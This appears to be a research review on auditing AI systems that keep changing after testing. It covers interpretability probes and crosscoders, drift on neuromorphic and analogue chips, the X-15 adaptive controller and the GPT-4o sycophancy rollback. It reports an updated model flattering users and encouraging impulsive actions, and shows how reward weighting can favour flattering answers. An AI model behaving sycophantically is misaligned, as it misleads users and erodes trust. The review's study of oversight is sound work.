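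*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) traced the circuit that a language model uses to track which object is in which box. Three fine-tuned versions of the model still had this circuit, with some extra parts, and it did the same job. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one task, which the model could already do before fine-tuning.

Training on less familiar tasks seems to change circuits more. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that new circuits emerged during fine-tuning, and that the connections between parts changed more than the parts themselves. An auditor who checked only that the listed parts were still there could miss the changed connections. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, circuits found before fine-tuning also did not predict how the model would work afterwards.

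The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that current fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to what a model already contains. That would explain why so many probes, dictionaries and circuits survive it. The review adds that if safety training is also a shallow edit, further training may easily undo it. The parts of a model whose explanations last longest may therefore not be the parts that keep it safe.

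### Comparing two snapshots directly

Researchers can build a new explanation for both versions of a model together instead of reusing the old one. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two or more models at once. The models share its entries, but each entry has a separate vector in each model. An entry with a long vector in the updated model and a vector of almost zero in the original should represent something the update added. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that this method can reveal changes nobody thought to test for, and suggests that it might have caught the update that made GPT-4o overly flattering in April 2025.

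Crosscoders can also make a feature look new when it has only become stronger. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps most entries inactive, and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this penalty can shrink an entry's vector for the original model to zero even when that model already had the feature.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, used a crosscoder to study catastrophic forgetting. They trained an image network on five two-class tasks in turn and compared snapshots of it. A feature's vector can shrink, or it can rotate towards other features and become harder to distinguish, or the feature can survive while later layers stop reading it correctly. Rebuilding the final layer to match the features' new vectors could repair this last kind of damage, but it restored accuracy only on the first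 task. In this small experiment, the old features had mostly faded.

Training a crosscoder is practical for a developer comparing two releases. A manufacturer with a million devices that each keep learning would have to copy the weights from every device, which the chip may not allow, and then train a new crosscoder for each comparison.

### Spiking networks and drift in the brain

Kashif and colleagues argue that spiking systems that keep learning need a different kind of explanation. Auditors would study how activity develops over time instead of static weights. They would examine the patterns it settles into, its rhythms, how closely units fire together and how large a disturbance the system can absorb. Kashif and colleagues offer no interpretability experiment to support this, and the measurements they cite concern speed and energy. They also overstate the contrast, since researchers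 already use probes and sparse autoencoders to analyze activity rather than weights.

Studies of spiking networks show that timing matters. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that explains a network's decisions by combining its weights with the times of its spikes. The explanations improved when the method also counted the absence of spikes. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) examined a spiking image network with 11.2 million weights. For each unit, it identified the group of units in the previous layer that tended to fire with it. The activity reliably indicated an image's class only in rare moments when many of the group fired together, and these moments could not be identified from the weights alone. Shuffling the weights destroyed this structure, but shuffling changes a network far more than a learning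 step does, and the weights stayed frozen during the analysis.

*Causal pieces* (2025) comes closer to the problem of changing weights. It divides the possible inputs and weights of a spiking network into regions, within each of which the same units and connections cause the output spikes. In principle, an explanation of what caused a spike would hold as long as learning stayed inside one region. But adding layers can vastly increase the number of regions, so a single update to a deep network might cross into another. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) measured something like the stability that Kashif and colleagues want auditors to examine, but by changing the inputs, not the weights.

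None of these studies tracked an explanation of a spiking network as the network learned. It is plausible that such networks need new tools, but the results above show that explanations can go out of date even in non-spiking networks.

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed neural recordings from mice that ran the same virtual maze for weeks. Their behaviour stayed stable, but 60% of the neurons with a strong preference for one location changed it within two weeks, a change neuroscientists call representational drift. A decoder, which is much like a probe, got worse as more days separated its fitting from its testing. Adjusting its weights by about 12% to 25% per session was enough to match decoders fitted afresh each day.

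*Synaptic motility and functional stability in the whisker cortex* (2024) models the part of a rodent's brain that processes touch from its whiskers. It suggests that a learning rule based on spike timing, which some neuromorphic chips also support, could by itself keep changing what individual neurons respond to most while the population as a whole stayed stable. If a chip drifted like this, an old probe could fail on a device that still behaved exactly as it did when tested. But *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* reproduces similar drift by changing only how easily neurons fire, so drifting activity doesn't prove that the weights have changed.

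### Checking safety mechanisms after each update

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking after every batch of updates whether the mechanisms behind a model's refusals are still in place. If 50 features implement refusal, an auditor could check those 50 instead of trying many prompts, and might see them weaken before the model's behaviour changes.

Mature tools for this don't exist yet, and the studies above suggest that even choosing the 50 features would be difficult. Only 5 of the 64 features that Galichin and colleagues found in the base model were still on the list after chat training. But chat training is what taught the model to refuse, so a list from a finished chat model might last longer through an owner's small updates. Even then, an auditor who watched only the refusal features could miss new problems. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent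 Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, argue that features overlap, so training that strengthens one also strengthens harmful features similar to it.

Checking circuits has a different weakness, even without updates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to that task. Finding the same large components after an update would therefore reveal little about refusal. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to the task but varied between examples.

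It also matters where in the model an auditor looks. Cao and colleagues probed their fine-tuned models at two points, and only the later one, just before the answer, showed any sign of weakened refusals. But the study doesn't show that this internal change came before the change in behaviour, so whether probing could give an early warning remains untested.

Probes are small enough to run on a device. According to Alpman and Altun, one needs 16 kilobytes of memory and a single multiply-and-add pass over the activations. A manufacturer could store a few hundred labelled prompts on a phone, run them after each update and compare the probe's readings with the model's answers. If the model refused as before but the readings had changed, the probe would probably need retraining. If the refusals had stopped but the readings had not changed, the probe would be measuring something that does not control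 refusals. In both cases, the manufacturer would still need the behavioural test that the probe was supposed to replace.

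## What measurements of learning chips show about reading, recording and copying weights

Probes, dictionaries and circuits are useful only if an auditor can access a model's weights or internal activity. Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic chips are hard to audit by black-box, white-box or outside-the-box methods. Tiny differences between the weights of two chips can change how a whole network behaves, so a black-box tester can't reliably repeat an experiment. Weight updates happen in analogue or low-level digital circuits, where a white-box auditor would struggle to record, freeze or reproduce them. Because the chips learn from whatever their sensors pick up, nobody can fully document the training data for an outside-the-box audit.

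Kashif and colleagues did not measure how hard it is to read or freeze any chip's weights. Their most detailed figures are for NorthPole, an IBM chip. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights and produced about 73 times as many tokens per second per watt as an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The model was already trained, and the chips only ran it. Elsewhere, Kashif and colleagues cite the same benchmark as evidence that neuromorphic systems learn continuously, but a test of inference can't show that. The benchmark gives no reason to think that NorthPole learns on the chip, and an auditor could treat the model it ran as an ordinary frozen model.

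How hard it is to audit a chip that learns depends largely on how the chip stores its weights. An ordinary microcontroller keeps them as numbers in its working memory. A digital neuromorphic chip also stores them as numbers, but spreads them across many small memories. In an analogue chip, each weight is a physical property of a tiny piece of material.

### What fits in a microcontroller's memory

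Pavan and colleagues survey learning on microcontrollers and list the hardware that researchers have used. The table gives the main types. Most of the power figures are estimates from manufacturers' datasheets, but researchers measured those for GAP9.

| Processor | Working memory | Clock speed | Power when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor built into a motion sensor | 8 kB | 5–10 MHz | About 1 mW |
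| Cortex-M0 | 20–520 kB | 48–240 MHz | 10–50 mW |
| Cortex-M4 | 60–400 kB | 64–180 MHz | 20–300 mW |
| Cortex-M7 | 64–512 kB | 84–480 MHz | 100–600 mW |
| GAP9 (several cores in parallel) | 128 kB–10 MB | 240–370 MHz | 19–66 mW |

Working memory, or RAM, is usually the tightest limit. A device also has flash memory, which can hold its program and any weights that never change. But everything that learning uses has to fit into RAM at the same time. Pavan and colleagues divide the total into four parts:

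$$M = M_{\text{features}} + M_{\text{buffer}} + M_{\text{learning}} + M_{\text{model}}$$

The device needs memory to turn raw sensor data into a shorter list of features, store training examples, calculate updates, and hold the part of the model that makes predictions. The stored examples often take the most space, but many papers leave them out of their memory totals. Most papers also leave out the RAM used by the device's basic software.

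Suppose a chip has 256 kB of RAM and its basic software takes 40 kB. Computing the features takes 80 kB. The device stores 100 examples of 256 features each, at 4 bytes per feature, which takes 100 kB. Its trainable layer has ten outputs and therefore 2,560 weights, which take 10 kB, and calculating the updates takes another 10 kB. That leaves 16 kB for monitoring, enough to keep only one earlier copy of the trainable weights.

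The spare memory can also shrink with use. Some methods learn by storing a new example or class average for each thing the device encounters, so a monitor that fits on the first day may not fit a year later. Energy is harder to plan for. None of the surveyed work on devices that track changing conditions reports how much energy the learning uses, so a designer can't look up how much battery would be left for monitoring.

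Pavan and colleagues also state, without testing it, that validation cannot happen on the device. They present this as a basic constraint of the field, alongside scarce labelled data and the need for the device to keep working while it learns. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. One brain-machine interface in the survey starts learning only when its accuracy drops below a threshold, so it must have some correct answers to check against. A designer could also store a fixed set of test cases in flash memory.

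The main difficulty is checking a device under the new conditions it is adapting to, because this requires new examples with known correct answers. Stored recordings could show whether a wake-word detector still recognises the voices its manufacturer tested, but not whether it recognises its owner with a cold.

White-box inspection is simpler because the weights are ordinary bytes, which the device's own software can copy exactly. An auditor who runs the copy on the same type of processor with the same software should get the same outputs. The manufacturer decides whether an auditor may take that copy.

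The training data are often lost, however. Most of the surveyed devices that keep adapting to shifting conditions learn from one reading at a time and then discard it. Devices that must retain old skills keep some past examples, sometimes in compressed form, so an auditor could recover some of their training data. These devices mostly use parallel chips such as GAP9. Pavan and colleagues report that such chips have no off-the-shelf development kit, so an outside tester might struggle to obtain one of the chips.

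### One learning step on Loihi 2

Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital neuromorphic research chip with 128 cores, each with up to 128 kB of memory for weights beside the circuits that use them. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, taught the chip to recognise 40 kinds of object in video clips. As far as they know, theirs is the first system on Loihi 2 to learn from each example before the next arrives.

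A frozen network on a separate computer turns each video frame into 1,280 numbers. The chip compares these with its prototypes, which are stored examples of objects. Each prototype is a list of 1,280 weights belonging to one artificial neuron.

The 1,280 numbers reach the prototype neurons as spikes that carry values. Each neuron multiplies the values by its own weights and adds the results to get a similarity score $y$, which is 1 for a perfect match. It then adds a fixed amount at every tick of the chip's clock until the total reaches a threshold. The neuron with the highest score reaches it first and fires, and its spike resets all the others. The chip's prediction is the object name attached to the neuron that fired.

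The separate computer compares the prediction with the right answer and sends back $r = 1$ if it was correct or $r = -1$ if it was wrong. If no neuron fires within 11 ticks, the chip treats the object as new and assigns an unused neuron to it. A circuit in each core called the learning engine can then change each weight $w_j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = \alpha\,(r\,x_j - |r|\,y\,w_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the input number for that weight and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The engine gets $x_j$ and $y$ from traces, which are small stored values that record the latest input and score. Every quantity in the formula is therefore available locally, and the engine never needs to know what the other weights are.

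In the original version of the algorithm, a processor rescales the whole list of weights after every update to keep its length at 1 (the squares of the weights add up to 1). The purpose of the second term was to keep the length close to 1 without measuring it. For example, a prototype with two weights, (1, 0), gives the input (0.6, 0.8) a score of 0.6. After a correct prediction with $\alpha = 0.1$, adding a tenth of the input would change the weights to (1.06, 0.08), which has a length of about 1.06. With the second term, the weights become (1, 0.08), which has a length of about 1.003.

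Rescaling would have required all 1,280 weights at once. On Loihi 2, a few small processors that normally handle occasional management tasks would have to do it. Hajizada and colleagues explain that reading, rescaling and rewriting a whole list of weights at every update would interrupt the cores and add delay.

This gives some support to Kashif and colleagues, because reading the weights takes time. But it also implies that the chip can read them, and an auditor would not have to read them after every video frame or write anything back. The network that Hajizada and colleagues timed has 384,000 main weights of one byte each, so a full copy of these would take up only 384 kB. They don't report how long copying them off the chip would take.

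The table shows the resources each system uses for one step, in which it makes a prediction and then learns from the right answer. The other systems ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. Accuracy is the final score after 25 rounds of training.

| Method | Hardware | Time (ms) | Energy (mJ) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, local rule | Loihi 2 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 90.0 |
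| Prototypes, original algorithm | Orin main processor | 0.54 | 3.52 | 93.0 |
| Prototypes, original algorithm | Orin graphics processor | 1.39 | 9.15 | 93.0 |
| Replay of stored examples | Orin graphics processor | 2.41 | 17.04 | 90.8 |
| Statistical classifier (SLDA) | Orin graphics processor | 2.15 | 20.17 | 96.2 |

Loihi 2's main advantage is its low energy use. With nearly the same algorithm, it used about one seventieth of the energy of the Orin's main processor but was only 1.6 times as fast. The figures leave out the frozen network and all communication with the separate computer, so they don't measure the time or energy needed to send weights to an auditor. Hajizada and colleagues timed the chip with room for 300 prototypes, but their emulation of the 25-round test used about 1,300, so the accuracy and speed in the top row come from networks of different sizes.

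On a shorter test of 40 lessons, the forgetting score (the average drop from peak accuracy) was 0.13 on Loihi 2, 0.11 for the original algorithm and 0.65 for a network with no protection against forgetting. Some of this drop occurs because the task gets harder as the number of classes grows. Hajizada and colleagues calculated the scores by testing every class seen so far after each lesson. This is a black-box test repeated 40 times on a learning system, so continued learning doesn't by itself rule out such tests.

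### Prototypes that the chip writes only once

The version that ran on Loihi 2 learns more simply than the formula suggests. It writes each prototype once, by copying the input into an unused neuron's weights, and never changes it again. In the formula, the weights and the score both start at 0, so with $\alpha = 1$ and $r = 1$ the change is exactly $x_j$. If the chip later misidentifies an object, it stores that input as another prototype. Software limitations prevented Hajizada and colleagues from running the full rule on the chip, so they tested it only in simulation.

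This is very different from the constantly changing weights that Kashif and colleagues describe. An auditor who had already examined 100 prototypes could confirm that they still matched their old hashes and then read only the new ones. But new prototypes can still change the chip's behaviour. Suppose the closest match to a picture of a cup is a cup prototype, with a similarity of 0.80. If the chip then stores a bowl prototype whose similarity to the picture is 0.85, it will classify the cup as a bowl, even though every weight from the earlier test is unchanged.

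Writing each prototype once also helps auditors. Each prototype is a slightly rounded copy of the features of one training example, so the weights are a partial record of what the chip learned from. An owner might not want this record to exist. The full rule would blend many examples into each prototype and lose that record.

The full rule would also use memory more efficiently. In simulations of the shorter test with the same similarity threshold, it needed 104 prototypes at full numerical precision, while writing each prototype only once took 242. Designers therefore have a practical reason to switch, once the software allows it, to weights that keep changing. With 8-bit weights like those on the chip, however, the full rule lost between 1.5 and 6.2 points of accuracy, because many updates were too small for such weights to store.

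Kashif and colleagues are also wrong to treat updates on such chips as inherently hard to reproduce. When two prototypes fire at the same moment, the separate computer sometimes chooses between them at random, but it generates the random numbers from a fixed starting value. Hajizada and colleagues state that every run of the learning process is therefore identical, bit for bit. An auditor with the starting weights, the inputs, the right answers and the random starting value could repeat the learning and should arrive at the same weights, but somebody has to store all those inputs.

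A copy doesn't have to run on Loihi 2, since an emulation of the chip in ordinary software came within 0.2 percentage points of the chip's measured final accuracy. For an outside auditor, the bigger obstacle may be legal. Hajizada and colleagues published their simulators, but licence terms prevent them from openly sharing the on-chip code, which depends on Intel's proprietary software.

### How analogue weights drift

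Some analogue chips store weights in phase-change memory, a material that an electrical pulse can switch between a crystalline state, which conducts well, and a glassy one, which conducts poorly. A cell can also be partly glassy, so its conductance can take almost any value within a range. After a pulse has set the conductance, it drifts downward according to

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

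where $G(t_0)$ is the conductance at time $t_0$ after programming, $G(t)$ is the conductance at a later time $t$, and $\nu$ is the drift exponent. A year is about 1.26 million times as long as 25 seconds. A cell with $\nu = 0.03$ therefore keeps $1{,}260{,}000^{-0.03}$, or about 66%, of the conductance it had after 25 seconds, and one with $\nu = 0.05$ keeps about 50%.

| Drift exponent | Left after 1,000 seconds | Left after one day | Left after one year |
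|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 90% | 78% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 80% | 61% | 43% |

Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, measured an average exponent of about 0.06. They trained a network in software to sort small pictures into ten classes, then stored its 361,722 weights on a prototype chip. Each weight was the difference between the conductances of two cells, so it could be negative. The network's accuracy was 93.75% after 25 seconds. Without correction, it fell to 10%, the same as guessing, within about 1,000 seconds.

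That is a dramatic failure for cells that had lost only about a fifth of their conductance. The network has 32 layers, however, and each passes a weakened signal to the next. A signal that shrank to 80% at every layer would end up at less than a thousandth of its proper strength. (The network also has shortcuts between layers, so the actual loss is less simple than that.)

A simple correction prevents most of the damage. The chip measures the total current through some of its cells at a fixed voltage, compares it with the original total, and scales up the outputs to match. With this correction, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for a day.

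A single scaling factor can't fully correct drift, because cells drift at different rates. Two cells that start at 20 and 10 units, with drift exponents of 0.03 and 0.05, fall to about 13.1 and 5.0 after a year. Scaling both by the same factor to restore the original total of 30 gives 21.8 and 8.2, so one is 9% too high and the other 18% too low. Joshi and colleagues attribute the slow decline that remained in their experiment to this kind of variation.

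A more thorough correction runs a set of known pictures through the network and recalculates the average and spread of the signals in each layer. This kept accuracy above 93.5% for a day, but it needed 2,600 pictures. Uncompressed, these would take about 8 MB, more than most of the microcontrollers in the survey could hold in RAM. An auditor would also have more to record, since the corrected averages affect the outputs just as the weights do.

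### Reading a weight that is never quite the same

Joshi and colleagues read all the conductances repeatedly over the day and used the readings to run the network in software, so analogue weights are not inherently hidden from auditors. But their chip was a research prototype, and a commercial chip might offer no way to read individual cells.

Readings also vary slightly because of read noise, the random fluctuation in a cell's conductance from one moment to the next. Two readings of the same chip will therefore differ, and a hash check on the weights will fail every time, even if nobody has tampered with the chip and it hasn't learned anything. Programming a cell is imprecise too. Shortly after programming, the typical error from both sources combined was about 3.8% of the largest conductance the researchers used.

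An auditor would have to accept readings within some tolerance. A change in thousands of weights in the same direction would stand out in an average, where random errors largely cancel, but a change to a few weights could go unnoticed if it was smaller than the noise. Repeated readings would help only somewhat, because much of this noise varies slowly and affects several readings in a row.

Newer cells reduce drift and noise. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell with a thin carbon layer alongside the phase-change material. When the chip reads the cell, most of the current flows through the carbon instead of the glassy region, where drift occurs. In one version of the design, the median drift exponent across 64 cells was 0.006. At that rate, a cell would lose about 8% of its conductance between 25 seconds and one year. Read noise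 relative to conductance was about a quarter of that in a conventional cell.

Calculations on the new cells were accurate to just over 5 bits, or about one part in 32, compared with the 3 to 4 bits that Syed and colleagues give as typical for the best existing analogue systems. The weights on Loihi 2, by comparison, have 8 bits and never drift. The test array had only 80 cells, and the researchers have not yet shown that they can make such thin films evenly across a whole wafer.

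Changes in temperature can also make an analogue chip behave differently from one day to the next. Syed and colleagues model conductance as proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$, where $T$ is the absolute temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $E$ is the activation energy, which sets how strongly a cell responds to heat. They measured an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts for the glassy material and about 0.10 for the new cells. By this formula, warming from 20°C to 40°C roughly doubles the conductance of the glassy material but raises that of a new cell by about 29%. Test results from a cool laboratory might not hold in a hot car unless the chip corrects for temperature.

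None of these chips learned during use. Joshi and colleagues trained their network in software, and Syed and colleagues programmed fixed values. Continual learning would wear out the cells because each update writes to them again. Syed and colleagues report that a cell survived more than a million programming cycles, which they consider ample for a chip whose weights seldom change. At one write per second, a cell would reach a million cycles in less than 12 days. Learning updates may be gentler than the full pulses in that test, but a designer would still want to limit how often each weight changes.

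### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" for learning that depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware. He explained that the learned values are useful only on that hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because the same program or weights can run on another machine.

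Suppose two analogue chips should each output 1.0 for an input of 1.0. Because of small manufacturing differences, chip A makes every signal 25% stronger and chip B makes it 20% weaker. If each chip learns separately, A settles on a weight of 0.8 and B on 1.25, and both output 1.0, since $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$ and $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$. But if someone copies A's weight to B, B outputs only 0.64. An auditor who runs A's weight in ordinary software gets 0.8 and might conclude that A is faulty.

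Each connection on a real chip has its own flaws, and some learning methods adapt to them automatically. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called equilibrium propagation. The circuit first settles into a stable state for a given input, then settles again while a weak force pushes its outputs towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference in voltage across its own cell between the two states. Because the real circuit produces both states, the weight changes account for its flaws. This makes learning more reliable, but it also fits the learned weights to that particular circuit.

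Ulmann and colleagues conclude that developers can't simply train a network once and copy its weights from one analogue chip to another. They would have to train or at least fine-tune it on each chip, and perhaps repeat this as the weights drift. If so, freezing an analogue model would not keep its behaviour fixed, and the chip might have to keep adjusting its weights to give the same answers.

Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too general. They added random noise to the weights during training, so the network learned to give the right answers even when its weights were slightly wrong. They could then store it on a chip without further training there, and its accuracy was 93.75%, compared with 93.87% for an ordinary version in software. They aimed to train a model once and use it on many chips, but they tested it on only one.

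A network that developers train to tolerate errors can therefore be copied fairly well, while one that learns on a particular chip may come to depend on that chip's flaws. Even a good copy is not exact, and two versions with these accuracies could disagree on up to about 12% of pictures.

Several of the tests that Bakman and colleagues, Chan, and Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for learning systems need copies of the system. The weights on a microcontroller or Loihi 2 can be copied exactly. With a mortal computation, the auditor has only the original device and may not be able to exactly reverse an experiment that changes its weights. If the device breaks, nobody can fully re-examine what it had learned.

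Kleiner points out that Hinton's idea can be read in two ways. A mortal computation could be an ordinary one that an outsider doesn't know completely or, on a more radical reading, one that goes beyond what standard models of computing can describe. Incomplete knowledge is enough to cause all the problems above, but the mild reading also suggests measuring the chip as a remedy. An auditor who found that chip A strengthens signals by 25% could include that increase in the software and get the right answer of 1.0.

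Doing this for a whole chip would mean measuring the behaviour of every cell. Joshi and colleagues built a software model that closely matched the decline in accuracy on their chip. The model draws each cell's drift and noise at random from measured distributions, so it can predict how such chips will perform on average, but not which answer a particular chip will give to a given picture.

The remaining option is to switch off learning and test the device itself. Drift continues during the test, but it slows with age. With a drift exponent of 0.06, a cell loses about 4% of its conductance during its second day, but less than 0.02% in a day once it is a year old. An auditor could therefore get more lasting results by waiting for a chip's drift to slow before testing it. This works only for weights that the device has not updated during that wait, because each learning update reprograms the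 cell and restarts its rapid early drift.

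## Records of deployed systems that changed after they were tested

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had a control system that adjusted itself in flight, and NASA recorded the adjustments. In November 1967 that aircraft broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Few other records show in as much detail what a self-adjusting system did and what people knew about it at the time.

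### How the X-15 adjusted itself

A control system steadies an aircraft by moving the tail against any unwanted rotation, and a number called the gain sets how far the tail moves. In a toy version, each correction changes the rate of rotation from $r$ to

$$r' = (1 - ge)\,r$$

where $g$ is the gain and $e$ is how strongly the tail acts on the aircraft. In thin air $e$ is small. With $e = 0.1$, a gain of 10 cancels the rotation exactly. If the aircraft descends into denser air and $e$ rises to 0.25, the same gain overcorrects. A rotation of 1 degree per second becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and the aircraft shakes harder with every correction.

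Pilots selected the control gains on two of the three X-15s. On the third, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the control system raised the gains until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then held them just low enough to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Only three numbers adapted, one gain each for pitch, roll and yaw, compared with the millions of weights in a neural network. The gains changed with current flight conditions and retained nothing from earlier flights.

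Pilots rated this system above fixed gains for flight in thin air, and it handled physical changes to the aircraft, such as a distorted tail panel. But when electronic parts failed in flight, pilots generally didn't notice, partly because the gains adjusted to make up for the loss.

The gains were often wrong, but this usually had no consequences. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could push them too low. They could also stay too high as the aircraft returned from high altitude, because slack in the mechanical linkage hid the small oscillation the system relied on. On two flights, the pilot's commands saturated the electronics and masked this oscillation. The gain rose too far, the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

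Other problems were unrelated to adaptation. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes how, in 1962, Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while an autopilot function opposed him by holding the aircraft at a set angle to the airflow. The function would have done this even if the autopilot's gains had been fixed.

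### What the adaptation did in the fatal accident

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight, which lasted less than five minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from its carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor begins to disturb the electrical system |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small steering rockets |
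| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The spin ends, leaving the aircraft in an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive system starts driving the control surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The motor started the accident, not the adaptive system. NASA's managers had not required anyone to test the motor under flight conditions because they didn't consider it critical to the flight. Barshi and colleagues also blame the aircraft's design and the ground controllers' failure to alert Adams to the malfunctions.

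The adaptation contributed at two points. During the electrical disturbance, the design of the adaptive gains allowed a fault in the control system to interfere with Adams's control of the aircraft. After the spin, the system began to oscillate, as engineers already knew it could near maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillating control surfaces overloaded the aircraft's structure. NASA's 1971 report instead attributes the breakup to forces from motions left over from the spin, which the saturated controls could no longer damp. In both accounts, the adaptive system was part of the immediate cause of the breakup.

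People could have interrupted the sequence. The evidence indicates that Adams forgot to switch off the adaptive system when he took direct control, and Barshi and colleagues think that switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The data that ground control received from the aircraft became erratic one minute after launch. One controller noticed and reported unusually large control movements, but the flight controller kept telling Adams he was in good shape. The staff who received these warning signs did not treat them as a reason to stop, though Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission.

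Control engineers have paid more attention to the controller. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the anomalous behaviour by simulating a detailed model of the original system, then proposed a provably correct replacement. A better controller might well have prevented the last oscillation, but it would not have fixed the motor or led anyone to abort the flight.

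The aircraft had completed 64 flights before X-15 Flight 3-65. Even if those flights had all been alike and independent, 64 successes would rule out only loss rates above about 4.6% per flight, with 95% confidence. The flights also weren't alike, since the accident flight was the first high-altitude one to run the experiment with the faulty motor. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) lists this as the only aerospace flight accident up to then to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That record is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety unless we know how many such vehicles have flown with people aboard.

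### Tay and GPT-4o

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users led it to post offensive messages. People often describe Tay as having learned this behaviour from the public. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) more cautiously cites it as an example of unintended uses that emerge after deployment. A chatbot can post something offensive because it repeats a user's words, because it continues a hostile conversation, or because new training has changed its weights. It is impossible to tell from the messages alone which of these happened, so although Tay is a good example of how badly a public release can go, it is weak evidence about changing weights.

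The record is much better for GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT when OpenAI updated it in April 2025. OpenAI changed the weights through further training on its own servers and released the result to everyone, so the model wasn't learning while people used it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

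Before release, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and the company decided to release the update.

OpenAI's early explanation for the problem is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

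A small shift in how training weighs two rewards can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, an honest answer gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.4 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.9.

| Share of users' ratings in the total | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

When the share is 30%, training favours the honest answer, and at 40% it favours the flattering one. If a developer started at 25% and separately tested three changes that each added 5 points, they would see no problem in any test, but all three changes together would raise the share to 40%.

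OpenAI hasn't said how much each change contributed, and outsiders had little information. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout. Users couldn't tell which version they were talking to, and researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. OpenAI admits that it didn't proactively announce the update and that its release notes contained too little information.

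But the problem was easy to notice and reverse because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they all got the model from one company that had kept the earlier version. If a sensor in one factory drifted in a similar way, perhaps only its owner could notice.

### A coding model that changes every few hours

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release a new version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours. Cursor first used real-time reinforcement learning on Tab, its code-completion model.

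Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns users' reactions, such as whether an edit stays in the code, into rewards and uses them to update all the weights. It then runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version if they show no significant decline. In a comparison on live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied replies from users 3.13% less common.

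Composer therefore learns from use, but each version is frozen while Cursor tests it, and the users who receive a release share the same weights. An outside evaluator would still struggle to keep up, because at the fastest rate a week-long evaluation would end about 33 versions after the one it examined. Jackson and colleagues don't say how large a decline counts as significant, or whether they compare each version only with the one before it. If they compare only consecutive versions, small losses could add up, as they did in Feng and colleagues' simulation of medical software.

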